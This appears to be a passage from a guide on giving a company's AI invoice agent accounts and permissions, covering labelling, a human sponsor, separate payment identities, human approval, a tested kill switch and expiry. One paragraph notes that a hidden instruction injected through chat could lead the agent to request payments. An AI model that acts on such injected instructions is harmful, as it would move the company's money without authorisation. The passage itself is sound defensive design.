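1. Write down what the agent has to do in the system.
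2. If the system accepts an agent identity for that job, use one.
3. If it accepts only users, look for another route, such as a shared mailbox or a connector, and estimate what it would cost to run.
4. If the other routes are impractical, create a user-like account for that system alone.
5. Set a date for repeating these steps, and let the account expire if nobody does.

For the invoice agent, the answers might look like this:

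| Need | User-like account? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' invoices | No | The agent can read the accounts department's shared mailbox |
| Create drafts and request payments | No | The finance system accepts invoice-agent-07 |
| Ask a supplier for an order number | No | The agent can send a template from the department's address |
| Show who authorised a payment | No | A delegation token names both Alice and the agent |
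| Answer colleagues in a chat channel | Yes, if they would use it often | The chat service accepts only users as participants |
| Use an old program with no other way in | Yes, if a connector costs too much | The alternative is likely to be Alice's password |
| Join the staff directory to seem more approachable | No | A shared address works, and the impression is misleading |
| Complete a single short task | No | The account would outlast the work |

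Attribution is not a reason to give an agent a user-like account, because an agent identity provides it more simply. Convenience can be a good reason, but the company should be able to name the people who would benefit and the software that causes the inconvenience. Doing an accounts clerk's work is not in itself a reason for an agent to have a clerk's account.

Suppose the warehouse staff do want to ask about invoices in the chat. The company can then create Ivo's account on these conditions:

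- **Label.** The display name is "Invoice agent (AI)", with no surname, photograph or employee record. Emails state what the agent cannot agree to and whom to call.
- **Sponsor.** The head of accounts answers for the agent and has a deputy who can stop it. If she leaves, the account stops working until someone else accepts the role.
- **Groups.** The account belongs only to groups on a written list, and administrators check older rules for "all users" before switching it on.
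- **Separation.** The user account covers chat and nothing else. Payments still go through invoice-agent-07, with its own task permissions and budgets.
- **Approval.** Alice or another person approves first payments to new suppliers on a device the agent can't use.
- **Stopping.** One action disables the user account and the agent identity and prevents both from getting new tokens. The company tests this before launch and knows how long existing tokens will keep working.
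- **Expiry.** The account closes after six months unless the sponsor can show that people still use it.

Separating chat from payments protects the company if an old group rule gives Ivo's account too much access, because invoice-agent-07 would not get those permissions. It helps less against prompt injection. The same model reads the chat and requests the payments, so a hidden instruction in one system could lead to an action in the other. The company could reduce this risk by using a separate agent for the chat that is only allowed to check whether an invoice has arrived.

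US officials disagree about how much human approval to require. At the October conference, Rojas doubted that agencies had enough staff to keep a person involved at every step, while Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be in the loop. For invoices, the company can let the agent write drafts without approval, since mistakes in them are easy to correct, but require a person to approve payments to new suppliers, which are rare and hard to recover.

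The agent needs stricter limits for the first 30 days because the company doesn't yet know what normal activity looks like. The agent could prepare drafts and answer questions while Alice makes the payments herself. She would have an incentive to read the drafts carefully, and the company would have a record of the agent's ordinary work before letting it spend money.

Most of the agent's work doesn't require Ivo. The company could start with invoice-agent-07 and the shared mailbox, and track how often warehouse staff ask about invoices. Alice can answer two questions a week, but for thirty a day, a clearly labelled account in one chat channel would make sense. That would be much better than warehouse staff asking to borrow Alice's password.
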